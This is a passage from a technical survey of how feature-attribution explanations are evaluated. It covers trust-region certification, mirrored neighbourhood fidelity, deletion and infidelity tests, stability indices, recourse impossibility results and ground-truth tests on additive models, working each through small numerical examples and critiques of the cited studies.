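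2. Each point on the middle sphere has a twin on the neighbouring sphere, in the same direction from the centre, with the opposite label. The flat boundary gets both right only if it passes between them.
3. The caps curve and the boundary does not, so it can pass between the twins on at most a third of the cap. On the rest, at least one of each pair is wrong, so the error on the two caps together is at least 1/3.
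4. The two caps hold at least half of the data in the ball, so the local loss is at least 1/6.

The proof requires the spheres to be extremely close together. In ten dimensions, the outer sphere is about three millionths of a radius from the middle one, and the inner sphere is even closer. The model's output changes twice within that distance, which makes the model far more sharply curved than most trained classifiers need to be. The theorem therefore shows that the region where a linear explanation is accurate can be exponentially small, but not that it usually is.

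For real models, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rely on an informal argument about images. They argue that SmoothGrad's pictures follow the outlines of one image so closely that the implied linear classifier would probably fail on almost any other natural image. This is plausible, but they did not measure local mass on a trained network.

### Trust regions

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, approach the problem from the other side. They take an explanation that someone has already computed and search for the largest cube around the explained input in which it stays accurate. They call this cube a trust region. For a model f and an explanation g with numerical outputs, the fidelity at an input z is

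F(z) = 1 − |f(z) − g(z)|

The trust region is the cube with the largest half-width w for which the fidelity is at least θ at every point. For the product x₁·x₂ and its gradient at (1, 1), the error is largest at the corners of the cube, where it equals w². With θ = 0.99, the trust region has a half-width of 0.1.

A trust region differs from a region with low local loss in two ways. The explanation must be accurate at every point in a trust region, so a single bad input rules out a cube, and the definition doesn't depend on where the real data lie.

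Nobody can check infinitely many points by running the model, so the search method, called Ecertify, tests a sample from each cube:

1. Test a cube of some starting half-width.
2. If every tested input has a fidelity of at least θ, certify the cube and try a larger one. The new half-width is double the old one or, if a larger cube has already failed, halfway to the current upper limit.
3. If a tested input falls below θ, use it to lower the upper limit. The new limit is the smallest of its distances from the explained input along each feature, ignoring those within the last certified cube. Try a half-width midway between this limit and the last certified one.
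4. After a fixed number of tests, return the largest certified cube.

Each test skips the part of the cube that has already passed, which saves many queries. Suppose the search on the product has certified a half-width of 0.1 and now tries 0.11. Only 1.6% of the larger cube violates the threshold, so 25 random queries across the whole cube would find a violation 33% of the time. All the violations lie in the new outer shell, where they make up 9.2% of the area, so 25 random queries in the shell would find one 91% of the time.

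Dhurandhar and colleagues propose three ways to choose the test inputs. The simplest draws them uniformly from the shell. The second picks random centres and tests inputs clustered around each one. The third does the same but repeatedly drops the half of the centres with higher fidelity, to use more queries around the rest.

For uniform sampling, the guarantee is that the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true lowest fidelity in the cube with probability at least

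1 − exp(−Q·p)

where Q is the number of queries per test and p is the share of a tested shell in which fidelity is that low. The bound approaches 1 as Q grows, but the user does not know p. If the explanation fails only in a small corner of the cube, p is tiny and the guarantee is empty.

Knowing how steep the model can be gives a starting value for how far an explanation holds. If the model's output changes at a rate of at most l, and the explanation is linear with weights w and exact at the explained input, then its error is at most 1 − θ at any distance up to (1 − θ)/(‖w‖ + l). This allows for the worst case, in which the model and the explanation move in opposite directions. For the gradient of the product at (1, 1), with θ = 0.99, the distance is about 0.0035, compared with 0.14 from the bound based on how fast the gradient changes.

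### Widths found in practice

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tested the search on a model with a known answer. Near the explained input, the origin, the model adds up its d features. The explanation gives each feature a weight of 0.75 instead of 1, so its error is a quarter of the sum. With θ = 0.75, the absolute value of the sum can be at most 1. In a box of half-width w, this value is largest at a corner, where it equals d·w, so the correct half-width is 1/d. The table gives the average results for uniform sampling.

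| Features | Correct half-width | Found with 10 queries per test | Found with 10,000 queries per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000063 | 0.000089 |

With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per test, searching by uniform sampling took about 5 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser took over an hour to find a similar answer.

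These results look better than random sampling can explain. With 10,000 features, a half-width of 0.001 is ten times too large, but the features of a random input in that cube mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and a violation requires a sum beyond 1, so ten thousand random queries would almost certainly find none.

The accuracy probably comes from the rule in step 3. If the search starts with a half-width of 1, it finds a violation at once and sets the new limit to the smallest of 10,000 random distances between 0 and 1. On average this is about 0.0001, which happens to be the correct answer. A comparison by Dhurandhar and colleagues supports this explanation, because the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions when they used the mean or the largest distance instead of the smallest.

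The two estimates of the guarantee disagree. For uniform sampling with 10,000 features and 10,000 queries, the probability of coming within 0.01 of the lowest fidelity is indistinguishable from 1 by one estimate and 0.07 by the other. The lower figure is more credible because, in a cube of the correct size, random inputs have a fidelity of about 0.999, while the worst corner has 0.75.

Dhurandhar and colleagues then certified LIME and SHAP explanations of neural networks on two image data sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and of boosted decision trees on two tabular ones. The tabular sets were heart arrhythmia records, with 195 features, and HELOC home equity credit applications, with 23. To certify SHAP, the researchers first had to convert its scores into a linear model, so the SHAP widths depend on that conversion as well as on the scores.

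The trust regions for LIME were typically much larger than those for SHAP. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the explained input but became inaccurate at a shorter distance from it. For one credit applicant, LIME had a fidelity of only 0.87 at the explained input but stayed above the threshold of 0.75 over a wider region. For another, LIME was below 0.75 even at the explained input, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had one. The better method therefore depends on the accuracy the user needs. The calculation for 10,000 features is a reason to doubt the exact widths for the images.

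The credit data also give some evidence about local mass. Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted to reuse one applicant's LIME explanation for others in the same trust region instead of computing new ones. They counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of features, as ranked by LIME, fell within the cube. This let them cover the data set with about a tenth as many explanations and less than 20% of the queries, while average fidelity for covered applicants stayed above 0.75.

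When 80% of the features had to fall within the cube, almost no explanation covered any other applicant. The training data had fewer than 7,000 applicants, so most strict trust regions, which require every feature to be inside the cube, contained no other real applicant. Reusing explanations worked because they often stayed accurate outside the certified cube, where the guarantee does not apply.

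*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) extends certification from one input to the conditions in which a whole system operates. It uses conformal methods, which set bounds from held-out data without assuming a particular data distribution. It certifies explanations in conditions where a lower bound on faithfulness stays above a threshold and an upper bound on instability stays below a limit. A separate certificate covers the predictions. The paper calls it a "silent failure" when the prediction certificate holds but the explanations are no longer faithful.

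### Testing explanations on real inputs

A common way to measure local fidelity is to add random noise to the explained input and compare the explanation with the model on the noisy copies. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, point out that many of these copies may be unlike any real input. They propose to swap the roles of the explained input and the test input. Let gₓ be the explanation computed at x, and let z be a random input near x. The usual measure, neighbourhood fidelity, and their alternative, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, are

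NF = E[ (f(z) − gₓ(z))² ]

MNF = E[ (f(x) − g_z(x))² ]

where x comes from the real data in both cases. Despite their names, both measure error, so lower values are better. NF computes an explanation at a real input and tests it at a noisy one. MNF computes an explanation at a noisy input and tests it at a real one.

The difference matters when features depend on each other. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and the model is

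f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)²

On real inputs the second term is zero and the model returns x₁. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature makes the features unequal, and the second term then adds 0.2 to the output on average. The linear explanation with the lowest NF is therefore x₁ + 0.2, which has an NF of 0.08 but is wrong by 0.2 at every real input. The explanation x₁ has an MNF of zero, because MNF tests it only where the features are equal.

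Minimising MNF means fitting each explanation to the real data, with more weight on inputs close to the one being explained. MNF is therefore suitable for studying how a model treats the cases it was trained for, but less suitable for studying how it would respond to an unusual combination of features, because MNF does not measure the model's behaviour there. MNF is also an average over inputs, so like the average local loss, it can have the same value whether errors are small everywhere or large on a few inputs.

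### How explanations generalise

LIME can generate any number of altered copies of an input, so it can always reduce the error from a small sample. Other explainers, such as MAPLE, fit every explanation to the same limited set of real inputs, with more weight on nearby ones. Their explanations can overfit, matching the model on the inputs used to build them but not on new ones.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on this effect. With high probability over the choice of m real inputs, and apart from constant factors in the last term,

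MNF on new inputs ≤ MNF on the m inputs + ρ·R·ln m

R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple models used as explanations. For linear models, it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs. The disjointedness factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods of these inputs overlap. It is 1 if all the neighbourhoods are identical and √m if none overlap.

Li and colleagues work out a simple case in which each neighbourhood holds a share λ of the data and ρ equals 1/√λ. Apart from the logarithm, the last term is then proportional to 1/√(mλ), where mλ is the average number of sampled inputs in a neighbourhood. With 10,000 inputs and neighbourhoods that hold 4% of the data, each neighbourhood contains 400 inputs on average, and 1/√(mλ) is 0.05. If each neighbourhood holds one ten-millionth of the data, nearly all of them contain no other sampled input. The factor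 ρ then reaches its maximum of √m, which cancels the decrease in R, so more data do not improve the bound until the neighbourhoods start to overlap. An auditor faces the same limit, because the accuracy of a local loss estimate also depends on the number of inputs in the region.

The bound requires the model and the neighbourhoods to come from separate data, and it applies to the average explanation, not any particular one. Existing explainers such as MAPLE minimise an error closer to NF than to MNF, so the bound applies to them only indirectly. Li and colleagues prove a related bound on the model's own test error, which is low if the model fits its training data and simple explanations with wide neighbourhoods match the model closely.

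Researchers tested the theory with neural networks trained on several small regression data sets. They used half of the held-out data to build linear explanations and the other half to test them. Wider neighbourhoods increased the explanations' error on the data used to build them, but on most data sets they also reduced the gap between that error and the error on new inputs. Over some ranges, the error on new inputs fell as the neighbourhoods grew, so the smallest neighbourhoods did not always give the most accurate explanations for new inputs.

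For some widths, ρ grew roughly as m^0.2, well below its maximum rate of m^0.5, without a sharp increase in MNF. These data sets have few features, however. Li and colleagues acknowledge that for high-dimensional data such as images, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which would make the bound trivial.

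## Perturbation tests and stability scores, and why they disagree

The explainability loss and mirrored neighbourhood fidelity both require real inputs close to the explained one. Many evaluations use less demanding tests, which alter the explained input and run the model or the explainer again. Faithfulness tests check whether the model's output changes as the attribution scores imply. Stability tests check whether the scores stay the same, usually without checking the output.

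### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. An insertion test starts from an input with little information, such as a blurred image, and measures how quickly the output recovers as the highest-ranked features return. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe seven tests of this general kind:

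| Test | Altered inputs | Sign of a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without its top features | The output falls a lot |
| Sufficiency | The input with only its top features | The output stays high |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked image regions replaced by random pixels, one more at each step | The output falls quickly |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred copy, a few more at each step | The output recovers quickly |
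| Prediction gap, important features | Random noise on the top features | The output changes a lot |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Random noise on all the other features | The output barely changes |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, set to a baseline | The fall in output correlates with the sum of the scores |

How much a model's non-linearity affects a test depends on how the test alters the input. Adding a little noise keeps the input in a region where the model may be nearly linear. Deleting features one after another moves the input much further, and each drop in output then depends on which features have already been deleted. The attribution sets the order of deletion, so two attributions of the same prediction are usually tested on different altered inputs.

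Interactions between features can also determine the result of a perturbation test regardless of which feature the explanation names. For example, suppose an explanation names one feature of the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline. Removing that feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, the best possible result for comprehensiveness. Keeping only that feature also gives 0, the worst possible result for sufficiency. For max(x₁, x₂), both results are reversed.

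### Infidelity

Most deletion tests use only the ranking of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed, also tests the size of the scores. Let φ be the list of scores and I a random perturbation, subtracted from the input x. Then

INFD = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

The term I·φ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. The user chooses the distribution of I, which may be small noise, the whole difference between the input and a baseline, or that difference for only some features.

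For the product at (1, 1), this choice decides which attribution wins:

| Perturbation | Infidelity of the gradient (1, 1) | Infidelity of the equal split (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| One feature set to zero | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both features set to zero | 1 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues derive the explanation with the lowest infidelity for a given distribution of perturbations. Its values are the coefficients of a linear regression of the fall in output on the perturbation. As in Han and colleagues' framework, the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values are special cases (the last two after multiplying the explanation by the input).

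Even the best additive explanation can have a poor infidelity score. Suppose the perturbation removes x₁, x₂ or both, with equal probability. The best attributions for the product are then ⅔ each, which still leaves an infidelity of 0.11 because an additive explanation cannot capture the interaction. An infidelity score therefore combines the explainer's error with the model's non-linearity over the chosen perturbations. One can separate the two by also reporting the lowest infidelity that any additive explanation could achieve.

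### Inputs unlike any real data

Removing a feature often produces an input that would never occur in practice. If the two features are always equal in the data, the model x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² from the previous section returns x₁ on every real input. At (1, 1) the output is 1, but setting x₂ to zero raises it to 11, and setting x₁ to zero raises it to 10. A test based on such deletions would rate both features as very influential and reject the explanation that the output is x₁, even though that explanation is right for every real input.

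Choosing a better baseline value cannot fix this, because any change to one feature alone breaks the equality. Image tests have a related problem. Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels may be almost meaningless, since the surrounding pixels still carry the information, so they delete square patches instead. A patch removes more information, but it also leaves a hole that the model may never have seen in training. If the output then falls, the cause could be either the missing content or the strange appearance of the image.

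These results describe how the model treats unusual inputs, which matters if users expect such inputs, but they are weak evidence about how the model reached a prediction on an ordinary input.

### Lipschitz estimates and maximum sensitivity

A stability score compares the explanation of x with explanations of nearby inputs. Yeh and colleagues describe two closely related measures over all steps δ no longer than a radius r:

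Lipschitz estimate = max of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

Maximum sensitivity = max of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖

The Lipschitz estimate measures how fast the scores change, and maximum sensitivity measures how far they change. Both are worst-case measures, but in practice people estimate them from random samples.

In the six-unit network, the gradient is constant around (1, 1.1) up to a boundary 0.07 away. With a radius of 0.05, the maximum sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate are therefore both zero. With a radius of 0.1, they are 1.4 and 20. Only 9% of the points within that larger radius lie beyond the boundary, so ten random samples would include none of them 39% of the time, and both measures would then be zero, indicating perfect stability.

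When the explanation is the gradient, the Lipschitz estimate measures how fast the model's gradient changes, which is β in the earlier error bounds. A bad score then means the model has high curvature, which also makes explanations easy to manipulate. It does not show that the gradient is wrong at x.

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the same scores for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity. They therefore look for ways to reduce sensitivity without losing fidelity, and find that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can improve both. For the earlier function x + 0.001·sin(2000x), for example, averaging smooths out the ripples in the gradient, so the scores are more stable and predict the effect of a step of 0.1 much better. Stability and faithfulness conflict when the function bends on the scale the user cares about, because averaging then removes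 real changes in the slope.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extend the idea of stability from changes in the input to other changes that a working system undergoes. They define explanation drift as the average distance between the original scores and the scores after a small random change T:

Δ(x) = E[ d( φ(x), φ(T(x)) ) ]

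The Explanation Reliability Index is then

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

An explanation that never changes has an index of 1, and the index approaches 0 as drift grows. Unlike the Lipschitz estimate, it averages over typical changes instead of searching for the worst one. The benchmark covers four kinds of change:

- Noise: the test adds Gaussian noise to the input.
- Redundancy: one feature becomes nearly a copy of another. The test compares the explanation with the copy's score dropped against a fresh explanation of the input without the copy.
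- Time: the test compares explanations at adjacent steps of a sequence, such as successive hours of electricity demand.
- Model updates: the test compares explanations of the same input from successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Sengupta and colleagues also define a version for shifts in the data, which compares average explanations before and after the shift, but the main benchmark results do not include it. They suggest reporting the mean of the separate scores alongside the lowest one, so that the mean does not hide a failure.

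The index depends on the units of the scores unless the scores are rescaled. A drift of 500 dollars gives an index of 0.002, while the same drift written as 0.5 thousand dollars gives 0.67. For noise, Sengupta and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the size of the explanation.

The researchers trained small networks on EEG brain recordings and on smartphone data about people's movements, and a recurrent network on Norwegian electricity demand. They used ten random starts and 500 random changes per test. The table shows the results for four explanation methods. DeepLIFT passes contributions back through the layers, and permutation importance measures the effect of shuffling a feature's values.

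| Data | Explainer | Noise | Redundancy | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.682 |
| EEG | SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.841 |
| EEG | DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.968 |
| EEG | Permutation importance | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.832 |
| Movement | Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.323 |
| Movement | SHAP | 0.755 | 0.765 | −0.289 |
| Movement | DeepLIFT | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
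| Movement | Permutation importance | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.833 |
| Electricity | Integrated Gradients | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| Electricity | SHAP | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.559 |
| Electricity | DeepLIFT | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.925 |
| Electricity | Permutation importance | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.930 |

The paper's main results table labels these figures as drift, for which lower is better, but its appendices discuss the same numbers as reliability scores, for which higher is better. The second reading fits the accompanying description of Integrated Gradients as very stable under noise. The negative figure for SHAP cannot come from the formula 1/(1 + Δ), which is always positive. An appendix describes the score for model updates as a cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of scores point in the same direction and can be negative.

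The results over time are harder to interpret because, for Integrated Gradients on EEG data, the main text converts a drift of 0.024 into a reliability of 0.977, while an appendix reports an average reliability over time of 0.58 for the explainers on the same data.

On the more plausible reading, SHAP was the least stable of the four methods under noise and redundancy on all three data sets. Sengupta and colleagues name redundancy as a dominant cause of failure, yet the other three methods scored above 0.96 for redundancy on every data set. Scores were lowest for model updates, but some of that drift in explanations is probably correct, because a network changes quickly early in training and a faithful explanation should change with it.

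Sengupta and colleagues' own method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction, so its perfect results are not an experimental finding. MCIR scores a feature by the information it adds beyond the features correlated with it. If a data set records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, neither column adds information beyond the other, so both score zero even when temperature alone determines the output.

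### High scores without information

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation has an index of exactly 1, and conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. To measure usefulness, they trained a linear model on the features that each explainer ranked highest. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the target that this model predicted.

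| Explainer | Index over time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.869 |
| Scores based only on the label | 0.630 | 0.728 |
| The same average scores for every input | 1.000 | 0.228 |
| Constant | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Among these four explainers, the more stable ones produced less useful features. Three of the four are deliberately crude, so this is not a general rule. Still, the least stable explainer was the most useful, which counts against treating stability as necessary.

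In a separate test on the electricity data, Sengupta and colleagues report that methods with a high index selected more useful features. Features from Integrated Gradients gave an R² of 0.72, and those from permutation importance gave 0.33. But the two methods have almost identical benchmark scores on that data, so the index cannot explain the gap.

Sengupta and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients to explain a larger image classifier. The explanation was stable, with an index of 0.992 for noise and 0.987 for model updates. But it was apparently not very faithful, because the scores highlighted edges and textures, and deleting the top-ranked pixels did not lower the output steadily.

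### Why faithful scores have to change

When a function is curved, an accurate explainer's scores have to change as the input moves. The gradient of x₁·x₂, for example, changes by exactly the distance the input moves. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, the gradient drifts by 0.125 on average, which gives an index of 0.89. For 10·x₁·x₂, the drift is ten times as large and the index is 0.44, even though the gradient is exactly right at every input in both cases.

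Sengupta and colleagues prove a stricter conflict for models whose output jumps. They call an explanation locally faithful if, for some positive constant c and all inputs x′ near x,

d( φ(x), φ(x′) ) ≥ c·‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

So whenever the output changes, the scores must change at least in proportion. If the output jumps at x, arbitrarily small steps can change it by η or more, and the scores must then change by at least c·η over those steps. Stability requires the change in scores to shrink to zero with the step size, so the scores cannot be stable at x.

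The result depends heavily on that definition of faithfulness. The gradient of a linear model fails it, because the gradient is just the model's weights, which stay the same when the output changes, even though they describe the model perfectly. Contribution scores with a fixed baseline meet the definition if they are complete, because their sum has to change with the output. The theorem therefore applies to SHAP on a decision tree, whose output jumps at every split. It does not apply to ordinary neural networks with continuous outputs, unless the scores explain the final yes-or-no decision instead of the continuous output that determines it.

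### Recourse and continuity

A continuous model can produce a conflict too, if the scores are meant to help people change an outcome. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study a user who can move at most a distance δ from x and wants to improve the output by at least τ. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever the user can succeed, the score vector points from x towards an input within distance δ that achieves this improvement. Only the direction of the vector matters, and any scores will do where the user cannot succeed.

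Their notion of robustness is also permissive, requiring only that the scores vary continuously with the input, however steeply. The theorem is that, under mild conditions on what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The function f(x) = x² shows the idea. Let δ be 1 and τ be 0.5:

1. Above 0.25, the user can raise the output by 0.5 only by moving right, so the score must be positive.
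2. Below −0.25, only moving left works, so the score must be negative.
3. A continuous score that is negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25 must equal zero somewhere in between.
4. In that interval both directions work, so a score of zero, which points nowhere, fails a user who could have succeeded.

The full proof builds a similar function for other goals and places it along a line in a space with more features. The proof does not depend on how the scores are computed, so the result also applies to more sophisticated explainers.

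How much this matters depends on how many users it affects. For x², SmoothGrad returns 2x and fails only at x = 0. Fokkema and colleagues give a worse case using Integrated Gradients on e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, where the score is negative everywhere except at 0. A user far to the right who wants to lower the output would read this score as advice to move left, which raises the output. This failure comes more from reading a contribution score as a direction than from continuity.

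Giving up continuity also has a drawback. Suppose a classifier accepts every point outside a circle, and an explainer directs each rejected user to the nearest accepted point. This always provides recourse, but two users on opposite sides of the centre, however close together, get opposite advice. The explanation is discontinuous only at the centre, but Fokkema and colleagues warn that everyone near such a point has neighbours with very different explanations.

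They also built a test that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, and LIME and SHAP gave nearly uniform scores. None of these scores would help the user, who could have gotten the picture accepted by darkening the background.

The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Directions to the nearest accepted input are then both continuous and recourse sensitive. Linear classifiers are a special case. An explanation method can also avoid the conflict by returning every direction that works instead of one list of scores. For x² near zero, the explanation would then be "left or right", and further away it could omit one option without forcing the remaining advice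 through zero.

### Comparing only inputs the model treats alike

A stability test arguably should not count a change in attributions against the explainer if the model's behaviour has also changed. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues make this objection in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) to tests that treat inputs as similar because they look similar or are numerically close. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to one image, their classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong. With noise of up to 0.06, it got 85% wrong, though the images still looked much the same. Large changes in the attributions would be unsurprising in these cases.

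They count two inputs as similar only if they are close and the model also gives them nearly the same logit, the raw score for the predicted class before conversion to a probability. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average change in the attribution over similar inputs:

OSR(x) = E[ ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖ ], where ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |F(x̃) − F(x)| ≤ δ

Here F is the logit, and lower scores mean greater robustness. To find similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative network for each explained image to produce variations that keep the predicted class and a similar logit. This takes about 46 seconds for a small colour image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

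Kiourti and colleagues compared OSR with existing measures on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and X-rays. For each data set they trained one accurate model and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. On the photographs, the accurate model was right 84% of the time and the other 57%. The usual sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients as the least robust method on the accurate model but the fourth most robust on the other. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the explainer and not the quality of the model.

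However, a consistent ranking may not be correct. OSR accounts for changes in the model's output, but not for changes in which features produce it. For example, the six-unit network returns the same output at (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) but relies on different features. OSR would treat these inputs as similar and penalise the gradient for reflecting a real change in the model's behaviour, while a constant explanation would again score perfectly.

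The experiments also show the tension between stability and faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by OSR but had the lowest faithfulness correlation. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were less robust but had higher correlations. Kiourti and colleagues leave open whether this is a general trade-off.

### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Faithfulness tests also disagree with one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give their best scores to opposing explanations of the same prediction. Their example is a model with four on/off features that returns 20 when all are on. Turning off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They compare three attributions, using single-feature removals for infidelity and the two highest-ranked features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

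| Scores | Top features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The model is fairly ordinary in that turning a feature on never lowers its output, but its features interact strongly. Turning off feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2, and turning off feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but turning off both lowers it by 19. Infidelity doesn't capture this interaction here because it removes one feature at a time, while the interaction dominates the comprehensiveness result.

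Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree only when features interact. In an additive model, the loss from removing a set of features and the loss from keeping only that set always add up to the same total, so a set that does better on one test also does better on the other. Infidelity can disagree with both tests even on a linear model, because it depends on the size of the scores. If the true effects were additive and equal to 12, 3, 2 and 1, doubling every score would keep the correct two features on top but raise infidelity from 0 to 39.5. Swapping the scores of features 2 and 3 would put the wrong pair on top but give an infidelity of only 0.5.

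The proof shows that reversals can happen but doesn't establish how often. Shanklin and colleagues use it to examine what kind of disagreement this is. They rewrite eight tests, infidelity and the seven in the first table, as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the responses into one number. Each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The tests therefore measure different quantities, so their differences cannot be measurement errors around one true value.

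They trace this to ambiguity in the explanations. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A list of scores could be a set of numerical predictions or only a ranking. Each reading requires a different test, and better measurement will not show which reading is intended.

### Choosing a test for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation means in the setting where people will use it, choosing a test to match, and publishing these choices with reasons. They apply this to the notices in which United States lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the input features.

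A notice explains why an application failed to qualify, partly to show applicants where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold over a profile well inside the approved range. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

The setting does not determine how an attribution should treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice listing the two largest factors would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor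 on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would see no reason in the notice to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases. A lender that ranks reasons by Shapley values would have to explain why shares of a joint effect should decide what applicants learn, and how the notice helps them find errors or improve their applications.

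## Experiments on models whose workings are known

When two faithfulness tests rank the same attributions in opposite orders, researchers cannot tell from the results whether the attributions or the tests are at fault. They therefore also test explainers on models simple enough for them to work out the correct scores. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier by hand in which some inputs had no effect on the class probabilities, so the correct score for those inputs was zero. The software library Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong case, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary model, users could have thought the faulty scores reflected how the model worked.

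The known answer used to test an attribution can describe either the data or the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence a trained model's prediction. A network may miss a weak effect or rely on an irrelevant background, and an attribution that correctly describes such a network would fail a test based on the data.

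### Additive explainers on additive models

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests these explainers on models that are sums of known parts. Each part depends on one or more features, and its value at an input is its true contribution to the output.

When a part of the model uses two features, there is no single score to compare it with. The MatchEffects algorithm therefore links each part to every score that shares a feature with it, and puts all connected parts and scores into one group. It then compares the sum of the scores in each group with the sum of the true contributions. For the model x₁·x₂ + x₃, the scores for x₁ and x₂ form one group and the score for x₃ forms another. At (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the first two scores must sum to 1, and the third must equal 1.

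Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features. They used them to test five explainers, LIME, SHAP, MAPLE, partial dependence plots (PDP) and SHAPR. PDP show the average prediction at each value of a feature, with the other features left as they are in the data. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features. The errors of all five grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors.

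Some explainers often failed to return an explanation, so their results do not all cover the same models. SHAP explained 91% of the models, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. LIME appeared to improve as features were added only because it had failed on the more complicated models.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data, some built as sums of smooth curves and others as sums of small neural networks. The table gives the average cosine distance between the scores and the true contributions. This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

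| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
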